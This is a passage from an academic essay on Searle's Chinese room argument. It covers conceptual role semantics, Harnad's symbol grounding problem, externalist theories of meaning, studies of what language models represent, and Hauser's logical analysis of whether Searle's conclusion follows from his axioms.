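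The philosopher Cem Bozşahin asked how Keller could have known that the water was the meaning and the finger-spelling the sign, if only formal symbols could enter her room. Rapaport answers that to her both were formal symbols, which differed only in their roles. He adds that the roles can be reversed. He grew up in New York City and did not see a real rabbit until much later in life, so he understood the animal through the word "rabbit" and pictures of rabbits.

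Another critic, Jason Ford, objected that Keller was never in a Chinese room, and that Rapaport and Searle use "syntax" and "semantics" in different senses. Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, replies that Ford has misunderstood the theory. But Rapaport and Searle do use "syntax" differently. For Searle, a syntactic process goes by shape alone, while for Rapaport, a syntactic relation is one that holds inside a single system. A relation between things that already have meanings could be syntactic in Rapaport's sense, but it would not be a counterexample to Axiom 3.

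Keller already used signs of her own before Sullivan arrived. She pulled people to say "come", and she doubled her hands on the ground to tell a friend that she wanted to hunt for eggs. She knew water as something to drink, and she still had a spoken word for it, "wah-wah", from before her illness. Her finger-spelling therefore became connected with something she already understood. Her case is good evidence that a person can learn what a word means by linking two inner representations. But Rapaport and Searle disagree about whether her earlier understanding of water consisted only of relations among markers.

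Rapaport, who defended strong AI, also devised a Korean counterpart to the Chinese room, in which a professor who knows no English becomes an authority on Shakespeare by reading him in Korean translation and writing articles that other people translate into English. The professor understands Shakespeare, so a translator between the expert and the audience does not rule out understanding. But the professor does understand Korean. Jahren (1990), in *Can Semantics Be Syntactic?*, defended Searle with a thought experiment built to Rapaport's own specifications, and argued that Rapaport's case convinces only someone who already assumes the foundations of strong AI. The Churchlands had similarly accused Searle of begging the question against strong AI.

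### Conceptual role semantics

Rapaport's theory is a form of conceptual role semantics, which philosophers such as Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed in the 1970s and 1980s. On this view, a symbol gets its meaning from the part it plays in a thinker's reasoning.

The word "and" is the easiest case. Suppose someone uses an unfamiliar sign between sentences. This person is always ready to infer either sentence from two joined by the sign, and to infer the joined pair from any two sentences asserted separately. It is hard to think what else would be needed for the sign to mean "and".

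Other words have more relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer state that represents kiwis because it is connected to a state for "bird" and a state for "flightless", and perhaps to stored images of typical kiwis. The state for "flightless" gets its content from a connection between a sign for "not" and a state for being able to fly under one's own power. That state has its own connections, and so on through a large network, which the encyclopedia compares to a mental dictionary.

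Harman adds that a system of symbols must do more than carry messages to be a language. Morse code carries messages, but nobody thinks in it. Someone could learn to tap out a Morse greeting whenever a friend appeared without knowing what the taps meant. By this standard, a machine that merely exchanges symbols with people has no language, and the important question is what part the symbols play in what it does between receiving one message and sending the next.

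Whether a conceptual role theory conflicts with Axiom 3 depends on how far a symbol's role extends in that theory. In some versions, including Rapaport's, the role consists only of the symbol's relations to other internal states. Harman's version also counts what normally leads a person to use the symbol and what the person then does. On his theory, a thought is about kiwis partly because seeing a kiwi tends to cause it. Block called such roles "long-armed" because they extend into the world.

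Only the narrower theories contradict Axiom 3. On a long-armed theory, a symbol's meaning also depends on its relations to things in the world, such as kiwis, so someone who holds one can accept that syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics. Searle would still disagree with them on other points.

In 1986, Block proposed a theory of meaning with two factors: a symbol's role inside the head and its relation to the world. The word "I" shows why one might want both. If you and I each think "I am in danger", our thoughts play the same role, since each of us will look for cover, but one is about you and the other about me. If I think "I am in danger" and you, looking at me, think "You are in danger", both thoughts are about me, but only I look for cover. The internal role explains what a thinker does, and the relation to the world explains whom or what the thought is about. On Block's theory,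 then, a purely internal network has something that deserves to be called meaning, but it lacks the part that relates symbols to the world.

### Searle's objection and the Chinese dictionary

Searle rejected all purely internal theories of meaning. Formal symbols, he wrote in 1989, have meaning only "insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them". On this view, the symbols in the kiwi network have no more meaning than those in the Chinese room. The man in the room could have a slip of paper for "kiwi", with arrows on it to the slips for "bird" and "flightless", and he would still have only squiggles and arrows. Searle also argued that a single pattern of symbols fits many interpretations, which bears on whether Axiom 3 is a truth of logic.

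The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that Searle's remark is true of logicians' symbols but not of a running computer. Conceptual role theorists can then say that meaning comes from the effects the computer's states have on one another. This reply relies on the causal account of running programs, so it faces the same question of whether Axiom 3 was ever meant to cover causal organisation. It also needs a reason to think that these particular effects produce meaning. The reason conceptual role theorists offer is that we judge whether people understand a word by what they can do with it in reasoning.

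Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who shares many of Searle's doubts, stated the best-known objection to the mental dictionary in 1990. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that looking up one string of symbols leads only to more strings. Someone who already knew a first language might eventually decipher the Chinese by using knowledge of the world and of other languages, as scholars have done with ancient scripts. But someone learning Chinese as a *first* language would go endlessly from one string to another without learning what any of them meant.

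*Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) quotes Harnad's conclusion that "cognition cannot be just symbol manipulation". Harnad argued that a system's symbols can be interpreted, but that the interpretation is "parasitic" on meanings in the heads of its users, as the meaning of a printed book is. To solve this, he proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses.

Rapaport gives two replies. The first is that real dictionaries often contain pictures, which are internal stand-ins for external things. But a picture helps a reader because the reader can see what it resembles, so this reply moves towards Harnad's remedy. The second, more serious reply is that the brain is the same kind of closed system. Everything we learn from the world or think about it is present in the brain as firing neurons, and a description of those neurons alone would be purely syntactic. Yet people understand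 things, so being closed in this sense cannot prevent understanding.

Harnad's argument shows that a newcomer could not *learn* what the words mean by reading the dictionary, which is weaker than the claim that a network of symbols cannot *have* meaning. The man who looks up squiggles stands outside the network and wants to know what it means, whereas on Rapaport's theory there is no reader apart from the network. The dictionary is also inert. But the brain, unlike the dictionary, isn't a closed system. Kiwis and water regularly cause changes in it, and Harnad can say that this is why its states mean something. Rapaport's comparison shows that neurons have no more direct access to kiwis than dictionary entries do, but it doesn't show that the causal difference is irrelevant.

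### Holism

Philosophers who do not share Searle's view of computers have found another difficulty with the theory that meaning is conceptual role. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore developed it, and their 1991 paper *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* became a standard target for the theory's defenders.

One difficulty for this position is deciding which relations count. According to holism, a symbol's meaning depends on all of its relations to other symbols. Suppose Anna has read that kiwis lay enormous eggs and Ben has not. Anna's kiwi symbol has a connection that Ben's lacks, so the two symbols differ in meaning. Since no two people have exactly the same beliefs, no two people would mean the same thing by any word. Holism also makes disagreement hard to explain. If Ben said that kiwis can fly and Anna said that they cannot, they would not be contradicting each other, because they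 would be talking about different things. Nor could Ben change his mind about kiwis, since a new belief would give him a new concept.

The natural reply is that only some connections matter, perhaps the one to "bird" but not the one to "lays enormous eggs". This reply requires a principled way to separate connections that belong to a word's meaning from those that merely reflect beliefs about the world. W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody can do this, and many philosophers agree. In the kiwi network, "flightless" looks like part of the definition, but a child who thinks that kiwis fly seems to have a false belief about kiwis rather than a different concept.

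Fodor and Lepore also argued that roles do not combine as meanings do. Anyone who understands "brown" and "cow" can understand "brown cow", so the meaning of the phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. But if someone believes that brown cows are dangerous, the step from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the phrase's role for that person, although it does not follow from the role of "brown" or the role of "cow". This argument works only if every inference counts towards meaning, which returns to the problem of deciding which inferences do.

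Rapaport accepts holism and answers that people negotiate. When two speakers realize they have misunderstood each other, they adjust their concepts until the concepts match well enough. A speaker might merge two concepts on learning that the John Williams who conducted the Boston Pops is also the composer, or split one concept into two on learning that the guitarist John Williams is someone else. Rapaport sees Keller's experience at the well the same way, as the moment when her concept of water came to match Sullivan's.

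Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, concedes that holism has in principle the problems that Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it can avoid them in practice. This seems right about conversation, since friends can talk about kiwis without having identical beliefs about them. His argument is less satisfying about what makes two concepts similar. If each concept is defined by its whole network, and no node in one network is the same as any node in the other, it is unclear what the two networks have in common. A defender can say that they have a similar overall shape. If so, the similarity should be measurable, and researchers have since measured it with language models.

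Holism is a problem for conceptual role semantics, but it does little to support Searle's argument. Fodor and Lepore question whether two thinkers could share a meaning. Even if they could not, a program might still have meanings of its own through syntax alone, which is what Axiom 3 denies.

### How much words alone can fix

The dispute with Harnad is partly about how much information a web of symbols holds, which researchers can test. Rapaport's group made an early attempt with a program that worked out the meanings of unfamiliar words from context. The researchers gave it sentences adapted from Thomas Malory's fifteenth-century tales of King Arthur, in which a white "brachet" runs into a hall beside a deer and bites it, a knight picks the animal up and rides off, a lady complains that it is hers, and the brachet bays. They also gave the program some general knowledge, for instance that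 only animals bite, that people can carry only small things and that only hounds bay. It defined a brachet as a small, white, valuable hound that can bite, bay and hunt. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines it as "a kind of hound which hunts by scent".

The program came close, although it took the property of being white from one particular dog. But it placed a new word among words it already had, so it resembles Harnad's second-language learner, who can draw on existing knowledge. It is harder to say what a system could learn if it started with only text.

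In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text could not learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing of English or of life on land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the speakers. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other speaker reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to say. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate, and concluded that nobody could learn this relation from the expressions alone.

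The bear example includes a prediction about behaviour that has not held for today's language models, which give sensible advice about bears. Unlike the octopus, however, they were trained on a large part of what people have written, including a good deal about bears, and the leading ones were also trained on images. The claim about meaning is separate, because it follows from the definition of meaning whatever a model can do.

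Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the definition in 2022, in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argued that a link to objects is not what makes a word meaningful, since many meaningful words refer to no object. On their view, a form of conceptual role semantics, meaning comes from how a thinker's internal states relate to one another. It follows that one has to examine a model's internal states to tell whether it has meanings, and that knowing it was trained on text is not enough.

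Mostafa Abdou and colleagues had already begun to do this in 2021, when they tested whether models trained only on text arrange the names of colours as people see them. They compared the models' representations of colour words with a standard map of colours, on which the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. The models had therefore picked up some of the relations among colours, such as orange lying between red and yellow, from the words that appear around colour words.

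In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples, drawn as small grids in text, of where an object lies when it is on the "left". They then tested whether the models could use "right" and other direction words that the examples had not illustrated. The smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, generalised to several new words. To check that it was not repeating examples from its training, the researchers rotated the whole grid world, so that every direction word applied to a new direction but the relations among the words stayed the same. The model could still do the task, but it did much worse when they assigned the words to directions at random.

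This result partly supports each side. The model had learned the structure of the domain so well that it needed only a few examples to map all of it onto a grid. But it did need those examples, because the relations among "left", "right", "up" and "down" are the same in a rotated world and so do not determine which direction each word refers to.

Geography has no such symmetry, and a model can learn a great deal about it. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave tens of thousands of place names to Llama 2, a language model trained only on text. They then fitted a simple formula to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. For places around the world not used in the fitting, the estimates from the largest version of the model accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation. The model contained something like a map, though the researchers needed true coordinates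 to find the formula. Their result shows that the model has this information, but it doesn't show that the model treats it as being about the Earth.

In a larger comparison in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues asked language models to rate about 4,400 words on many scales that thousands of people had already used to rate them. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. Others asked how much people experience a thing by sight or smell, or through actions of the hand or foot. The models agreed well with people on the scales that did not involve the senses or movement, less well on the sensory scales, and least on those about movement. Models that had also learned from images did better on the scales related to vision. Text therefore seems to convey some concepts better than others, and much of what people know about a flower or a hammer is poorly represented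 in words.

Dominik Schnaus and colleagues came closest to testing Harnad's dictionary in another 2025 study. They took one model trained on images and another trained on text, neither of which had seen pictures paired with words, and tried to match categories of pictures with words using only the distances within each model. For example, if pictures of cats lie closer to those of dogs than to those of lorries, the three matching words should show the same pattern. They found the right match for many small sets of categories. In those cases, the relations among words contained enough information to identify which word goes with which pictures, without any example pairs.

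This is good evidence against the idea that a network of words is compatible with almost any interpretation. It also helps conceptual role theorists with the problem of holism, because it shows that two networks with no shared parts can have measurably similar structures.

None of these experiments refutes Axiom 3, however. They show that relations among words carry information about colours, places and animals, which Searle never denied. The Chinese symbols in his room also carried information about hamburgers to anyone outside who could read them. Searle denied that carrying such information is enough for a system to understand, and the experiments test only for the information. Somebody who already accepts Piantadosi and Hill's theory can take the recovered structure as a measure of how much meaning a model has, while somebody who accepts Searle's or Harnad's can take it as a measure of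 how much a reader could learn from the model.

The experiments also cannot isolate syntax in the way the axiom requires. The models trained on text by people who had seen oranges and visited Vienna, and the patterns in that text are there because of what those people saw. A text-only model is therefore connected to oranges through a chain of writers. If it does have thoughts about oranges, the experiments don't show whether it has them because of the patterns inside it or because of where those patterns came from.

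## The position that meaning comes from causal links to the world

Externalists about content think that a system's states get their content from causes outside it, such as the oranges that people wrote about in a language model's training text, rather than from the patterns inside it. They can accept Axiom 3, because a program's rules relate symbols only to other symbols. They don't think the axiom counts against thinking machines, because a machine can run a program and also have the right connections to the world.

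The view spread at about the time Searle published the Chinese room argument. Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain kept in a vat all its life, with a computer feeding it artificial signals, could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. Its word "vat" has never had a causal connection to vats, so it does not refer to them. Searle had taken the opposite view a year earlier, in his reply to the argument's first critics. He wrote that if he were a brain in a vat, he could have exactly the mental states he has now, though most of them would be false.

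### How a state comes to mean "kiwi"

Philosophers including Dennis Stampe, Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed externalist theories. In the simplest version, a state means "kiwi" if kiwis cause it, much as smoke indicates fire. The state can belong to a brain, a computer or a system of water pipes, since only the causal connection matters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that produces the sentence "I am now in the clock-room." Suppose the robot has a microphone, and the ticking in the clock-room puts it into an internal state that makes it print the sentence. A second robot running the same program is standing in the corridor. The sentence is about the robot in the clock-room because that robot's location caused it. A reader who thinks the other robot printed it is mistaken. Similarly, a photograph of Alan Turing is still a photograph of Turing even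 if someone mistakes it for a picture of another man. On this view, what a state is about does not depend on how anyone interprets it.

The example also suggests an answer to Searle's remark that the man's symbols could equally well be chess moves or stock-market predictions. The program alone may allow all these interpretations, but the robot's printed sentence is causally connected to a room and not to a chessboard.

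The simplest version, on which a state means whatever causes it, cannot account for error. Suppose a robot has a state that kiwis normally trigger, but hedgehogs sometimes trigger it at dusk. On this version the state means "kiwi or hedgehog", so the robot is right both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fodor proposed in 1987 that the state means "kiwi" because the hedgehog connection depends on the kiwi connection. Hedgehogs trigger the state only because kiwis do, whereas kiwis would still trigger it if the robot had better eyesight and hedgehogs no longer did. This gives the right answer, but it is hard to say what in a brain or a machine would make the hedgehog connection depend on the kiwi connection rather than the reverse.

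### Dretske's requirement of the right history

Dretske explained a state's meaning by its history. Suppose a dog learns to avoid kiwis because a trainer punishes it for approaching them. Some state of the dog's brain correlates with the presence of kiwis, and because of this correlation, learning gives that state control over the dog's behaviour. The state now has the function of indicating kiwis, and it fails to perform that function when a hedgehog triggers it.

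Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, and that people add by using them. An engineer chose the machine's states to serve other people's purposes, so the functions of those states are not the machine's own. Dretske thought that only natural selection or learning produces states with genuine content, and most machines lack such a history. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced a molecule-for-molecule copy of you, this "Swampman" would talk as you do, but on Dretske's account it would have no beliefs. Its states would be like counterfeit money, which may look exactly like real money but has the wrong origin.

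Many people find this verdict hard to believe, since Swampman would answer any question about kiwis as well as you would. A defender can reply that some ordinary concepts also depend on causal history. A mark on the skin that looks just like a scar is not one unless a wound caused it.

Dretske's theory implies that two machines could run the same program, and even have the same sensors, and still differ in whether their states mean anything. So he accepts Axiom 3, but his reasons also count against Searle's claim that the brain's internal operations are causally sufficient for mental states. Swampman's brain has all the present causal powers of an ordinary human brain, but on Dretske's account it has no beliefs. Externalists agree with Searle that a program is not enough for meaning, but many would say the same of a brain by itself.

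Dretske's requirement does not rule out thinking machines. According to the encyclopedia, an artificial system could apparently acquire the right history by learning.

### The camera and the man in the room

Searle discussed an early form of this position, the robot reply, in 1980. Its supporters proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see and handle hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the proposal with causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because of a causal relation between them.

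Searle answered by putting the man and his rule book inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the robot's camera, and some of the symbols the man hands back move its legs. He doesn't know this, so the camera only gives him more symbols to process.

In his replies to critics, Searle used the same idea against causal theories. Even if the symbol for egg foo yung, a Chinese omelette, does have a causal connection with egg foo yung, the man has no way of knowing that, so the symbol remains a squiggle to him.

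This shows that a causal connection need not be apparent to whoever handles the symbols. Externalists already accept that, because on their theories a system's states can have meaning without the system knowing that they do, just as people thought about water long before anyone knew how brains respond to it. Searle's answer works against them only if content has to be available to the man, and Searle does not argue for that here. It is also unclear why the man's knowledge should matter, since he and the robot might answer the same question differently. The robot might say "I see you!" when asked in Chinese what it sees, while the man, asked in English over the telephone, would say he sees the same four walls.

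Searle's example raises a difficulty for the simplest theories. Temperature reliably affects the height of the mercury in a thermometer, but a thermometer understands nothing. The philosopher Georges Rey therefore combined causal connections with the right internal organisation. His "modest mind" perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and representations of the world, and translates sentences into its own internal code. Rey thinks we would have to explain its behaviour in the same terms as a Chinese speaker's.

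### Fodor and Searle, 1980 and 1991

Fodor was the most prominent critic to accept Searle's premise but reject his conclusion. In his 1980 commentary he agreed that running the same program as a brain "is not, in and of itself, sufficient" for having beliefs. But he thought Searle was wrong about robots, because a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs about it. Nobody yet knew what the right connections were, though a connection that runs through a man sitting in the robot's head is presumably not one of them. Fodor accused Searle of inferring from the failure of this one odd connection that no connection would work.

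This is a fair criticism of the inference, but Fodor has to explain why the causal connection doesn't supply meaning when the man is part of it. Each camera signal still leads by a fixed rule to the same movement of the robot's arm as it would if a chip replaced him.

In *Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room* (1991), printed with a reply by Searle in David Rosenthal's anthology *The Nature of Mind*, Fodor stopped relying on the robot reply and proposed a stricter definition of running a program, on which each symbol must directly cause its effect. In the room, a symbol produces the next one only because a man reads it and looks up a rule. By this definition, the man does not run the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs, so his ignorance of Chinese is, in Fodor's word, "irrelevant" to whether a system that did run it would speak Chinese.

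Searle called Fodor's objection "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms he had received. He said that on Fodor's view the man fails to carry out the steps of the program precisely because he sets out to carry them out, and that Fodor had given no argument for this extraordinary claim.

Searle has the stronger argument in this exchange. Turing's paper machine also had a person between its symbols, and many programs on ordinary computers run through another program that reads their instructions one at a time. A ban on intermediaries would therefore exclude many computers, unless Fodor could explain why an intermediary with a mind is worse than one without.

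Fodor also gave up a strong position for a weaker one. In 1980 he could accept both Searle's story and Axiom 3, because his defence of thinking machines did not depend on denying either. His 1991 definition rules out the man in the room as a counterexample, but an externalist does not need to rule him out.

### Harnad's symbol grounding

Stevan Harnad edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that published Searle's 1980 paper. He came to think that Searle was right about pure symbol manipulation, and in 1990 he drew on this point to pose what he called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself and not only to the people who interpret them.

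Harnad proposed to solve the problem of the Chinese-only dictionary by building meaning up from the senses in stages. A system first forms copies of the patterns that reach its sensors, such as the shape that a horse casts on the retina. From many such patterns it learns which features distinguish horses from everything else. It can then attach the symbol "horse" to whatever has those features, and it can learn to apply "stripes" in the same way. Once it has these grounded symbols, it can define others by combining them. Someone who has never seen a zebra but knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes could recognise the first one they see. Only this last stage works like an ordinary program, and the symbols it manipulates are already connected to the senses.

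This gave Harnad a reply to Searle's example of the man in the robot. Turning light into a signal is a physical process, and describing the process does not carry it out, just as simulating a furnace does not heat a room. If the man receives only the camera's output, he is not doing everything the robot does, so his ignorance does not show that the robot lacks understanding. If he also does the camera's work, he sees the hamburger and is no longer cut off from what the symbols refer to.

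Searle replied in 1993 that Harnad was trying to rescue a line of research that the Chinese room argument was meant to end. Harnad did not claim that grounding was enough for a mind, and he later argued that a robot with fully grounded symbols might still lack the *feeling* of understanding. He also thought his proposal counted against Fodor's view of thought, because sensing is not symbol manipulation.

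### What the robot reply concedes

Searle also answered that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" that cognition is not symbol manipulation alone. Tim Crane, who thought meaning might "get a foothold" in the room once the world had some impact on it, agreed that the reply concedes this.

Two robots could run the same program, one in New Zealand and the other on a distant planet whose birds look exactly like kiwis but belong to a different species. If meaning comes from causal links to the world, as externalists hold, the robots have thoughts about different birds, so the program does not determine what either is thinking about. Anyone who accepts this has given up the claim that having a mind is nothing more than running a program.

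Whether the robot reply also concedes a point about strong AI depends on what the "right inputs and outputs" are in the definition of strong AI that McCarthy quoted in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium*. If the inputs are the symbols from the robot's camera, the robot reply goes beyond strong AI. If they are the birds in front of the camera, the robot reply is a version of strong AI, and Searle needs his argument about the man in the room to answer it.

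Computationalism survives in either case, because it is a thesis about how a mind processes symbols and leaves open where they get their meanings. A vending machine accepts or rejects a coin only by its size and weight, yet whether the coin is money depends on whether a mint issued it. Similarly, each step of a mind's reasoning might depend only on the shapes of its symbols, while what the reasoning is about depends on where the symbols came from. Fodor held a view of this kind. So Searle's answer refutes only the version of computationalism on which the computation inside the machine is enough for meaning. Searle seems to have agreed, since he treated whether the brain is a digital computer as a separate question.

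Fodor raised a problem for this division of labour in 1994, when he asked how a process that "merely transforms one symbol into another" could guarantee the causal relations that give the symbols their meanings. A robot that sees a kiwi and infers that the bird can't fly is right only if its internal rules fit the facts about kiwis, and no rule for handling symbols by their shape can ensure that by itself. Something else, presumably learning or evolution, has to keep the rules matched to the facts.

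### Which grounding problem to solve

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that computationalists cannot explain how symbols acquire their connections to the world. If the mind computes over symbols that already have meanings, those meanings existed before the computing began and must be innate. If it computes over meaningless symbols, it has to ground them without attention, interest or intention, because these already have content. Müller thinks this is impossible. The word "gold" has causal relations with jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and fake gold, as well as with the metal. Following Putnam's later criticism of causal theories, he holds that only a speaker's desire to refer to the metal picks out the right relation.

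The argument depends on that last claim. Fodor and Dretske tried to show that a pattern of dependence (Fodor) or a history of learning (Dretske) can pick out the right relation without anyone intending it. Neither theory is generally accepted, but a computationalist needs only one such theory to be true. Fodor was willing to accept Müller's other conclusion, that some meanings are innate.

In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) asks what a solution would have to achieve. Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo had proposed a strict test, under which a system must start with no innate meanings and receive none from outside. Floridi's candidate was a simple device that follows walls and associates symbols with its own actions. Müller objects that only something with goals can use a symbol rightly or wrongly. If the device has goals, someone built them in,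 so it fails the test. If it has none, it cannot use symbols rightly or wrongly, any more than a sunflower can by turning towards the sun.

Müller also rejects the roboticist Luc Steels's 2008 claim that robots communicating about their surroundings had solved the symbol grounding problem. He objects that the programmers decided what counted as successful communication, and that a model of a process need not have the effects of the real one, just as a model of lactation does not produce milk.

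Müller distinguishes two problems, by analogy with Chalmers's easy and hard problems of consciousness. The easy one is to explain the behaviour and function of meaning and reproduce them in machines. The hard one is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning at all, which he thinks involves conscious experience. He recommends working on the easy problem, which is sensible advice for engineers, but Searle's argument is about the hard one.

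### Do language models refer to anything?

Language models revived the question in a new form because they compute over vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than symbols like Harnad's "horse". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how these vectors could be about anything outside the model. They distinguish several things called grounding, such as a connection to the senses and a connection to the things words refer to, and argue that reference is what matters here.

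It then applies externalist theories of the kind that Dretske defended. Developers often fine-tune a model on human feedback. People rate its answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. If the raters prefer true answers, the adjustment favours internal states that correlate with the facts. These states then have a history that connects them to the world, as the dog's kiwi state does. Coelho Mollo concludes that certain models meet the conditions for intrinsic meaning, and that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This contradicts both the robot reply and Harnad.

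The disjunction problem returns here. Raters reward answers that *seem* true to them, and they cannot check everything. Training might therefore give a state the function of indicating that a kiwi cannot fly, or of indicating that a rater will believe so. When raters are well informed, the two coincide, and the training history does not obviously settle which function the state has. Training in which a computer checks the result, for instance by running a program the model has written, avoids this difficulty, but it connects the model to programs rather than birds.

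In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Rhee (2026) thinks that the debate has also neglected what happens inside the model. Rhee calls a word's relations to the world, as they appear in language, its referential profile. Because a model has a limited number of dimensions, it has to spread each profile over many of them and may store several profiles on top of one another. It recovers the relevant one from the context. Rhee is more cautious than Coelho Mollo and concludes only that models may have a "derivative", language-mediated form of reference.

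A language model's reference could be "derivative" in two senses, and Searle could accept only the second. It could be borrowed but still the model's own, like that of people today who refer to Aristotle through a long chain of speakers, only the earliest of whom met him. The model would then have what externalists say a mind needs in order to think about things it has never encountered. Or its words could refer to things only because people read them that way, like the words in a printed encyclopedia. Its connection to the world would then run entirely through its writers and readers, as Searle said of the symbols in his room.

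## Does the conclusion follow from the axioms?

Most of the critics discussed so far dispute what an axiom means or whether it is true. A separate question is whether Conclusion 1 follows from Axioms 1 to 3. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so a valid argument can have false premises.

Searle wrote in 1988 that anyone who challenges his theses should specify which axioms and which derivations they are challenging. Hauser's 1997 paper opens with this demand and takes it literally, translating the derivation into the notation of modern logic. This requires choosing between readings that Searle's English leaves open. The derivation is invalid on the plainest reading but valid on a stronger one.

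### The plain reading

The simplest translation uses *P* for being a program, *F* for being formal, *M* for being a mind and *S* for having semantics. The sign ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | ∀x(Px → Fx) | All programs are formal. |
| Axiom 2 | ∀x(Mx → Sx) | All minds have semantics. |
| Axiom 3 | ¬∀x(Fx → Sx) | Not everything formal has semantics. |
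| Conclusion 1 | ¬∀x(Px → Mx) | Not all programs are minds. |

"Program" here means only the programs that strong AI is about, those that would converse or reason in the right way. Without this restriction, the conclusion would not challenge strong AI, which has never been a claim about every program.

All three premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose the world contained only a meaningless string of letters, which is not a program, and a few programs, each of which is a mind with its own contents.

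| | Program | Formal | Semantics | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string | no | yes | no | no |
| Each program | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every program in this world is formal and every mind has semantics, so Axioms 1 and 2 are true. The string is formal and has no semantics, so Axiom 3 is true as well. But every program is a mind, so Conclusion 1 is false.

On this reading, the conclusion does not follow, because a single formal thing without semantics makes Axiom 3 true, and that thing need not be a program. One could argue in the same way that all poodles are dogs, all show champions have pedigrees, and not all dogs have pedigrees, so not all poodles are show champions. But one mongrel makes the third premise true, even if every poodle is a show champion.

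Strengthening Axiom 3 to "nothing formal has semantics" would close the gap, since programs would then have no semantics and could not be minds. Hauser rejects this repair because the stronger axiom is plainly false. Printed sentences have both syntax and meaning. Searle would not accept the stronger axiom either, since he thinks thoughts in words have both syntax and semantics.

### Not just any syntax, or no syntax at all

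"Syntax is not sufficient for semantics" could mean that some syntax comes without meaning, or that no syntax, however elaborate, brings meaning with it. Similarly, "money is not sufficient for buying a house" could mean that some sums are too small, which is obviously true, or that no sum is large enough. A logician's uninterpreted calculus, or Melnyk's learner of Russian grammar, shows that the first reading of Searle's claim is true. But strong AI is the claim that the *right* syntax brings meaning with it, so Searle needs the second reading to refute it.

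Hauser states that claim explicitly in a second, more complicated translation. He treats being formal as a feature of properties instead of things, uses letters such as *X* to stand for any property, and adds the sign □ for "necessarily". Here, a property guarantees semantics if nothing could have the property and lack semantics.

- Axiom 1: F(P). Running the program is a formal property.
- Axiom 2: □∀x(Mx → Sx). Necessarily, all minds have semantics.
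- Axiom 3: ∀X(F(X) → ¬□∀x(Xx → Sx)). No formal property guarantees semantics.
- Conclusion 1: ¬□∀x(Px → Mx). Running the program does not guarantee having a mind.

Searle had given him some grounds for this in a 1989 reply to a critic, explaining that by Conclusion 1 he meant that it is possible to have the program without the mind.

On this modal reading, so called because it concerns what is possible and necessary, the conclusion follows in three lines:

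1. Running the program is a formal property, and no formal property guarantees semantics, so something could run the program and have no semantics.
2. Nothing could be a mind without having semantics, so that thing would not be a mind.
3. So something could run the program and not be a mind.

The proof works for any program *P*, so its full conclusion is that no program guarantees a mind. This contradicts strong AI, which holds that some program does. It also implies that no program is constitutive of a mind, because anything constitutive of a mind would guarantee one.

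Line 2 is justified only if Axiom 2 is a necessary truth. If all minds merely happened to have contents, the thing in line 1 could still be a mind without them. Searle offered the axiom as an obvious fact, but it is not obviously necessary. A creature that felt only a vague anxiety about nothing in particular would arguably have a mind without contents. Hauser avoids the problem by using "mind" as shorthand for having mental states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. This makes Axiom 2 true by definition, but Conclusion 1 then no longer covers feelings that are not about anything.

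Given Axiom 1, the repaired Axiom 3 already implies that no program guarantees semantics. The derivation then needs only the premise that minds need semantics, which few people on either side dispute. This makes precise the Churchlands' complaint that the argument depends almost entirely on Axiom 3. Believers in strong AI can accept the plain version of the axiom but not the repaired one. Some of the derivation's appeal may come from readers who accept the plain version and don't notice that Searle needs the other.

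### Hauser's challenge

Hauser accepts that the modal version is valid, but he thinks its Axiom 1 is false, because running a program involves more than syntax. In his view, then, Searle's argument is invalid on one reading and has a false premise on the other. He challenges Searle, or anyone else, to state true axioms from which something like Conclusion 1 follows, using any logical tools they like.

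Part of this challenge is easy to meet if formal properties can involve causes and effects. Running a program is then a formal property, so the first axiom is true and the three-line proof is still valid. But the third axiom, that syntax does not suffice for semantics, must then cover causal organisation too, and Chalmers would reject that version of it.

### Going straight from the room to the conclusion

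Searle did not need a principle about all syntax to reach Conclusion 1. The man in the room isn't following just any formal rules, since his rule book is already the program that strong AI is about. If the story shows anything, it shows directly that running the program does not guarantee semantics. Hauser points out that a shorter argument is then available:

- Minds have semantics.
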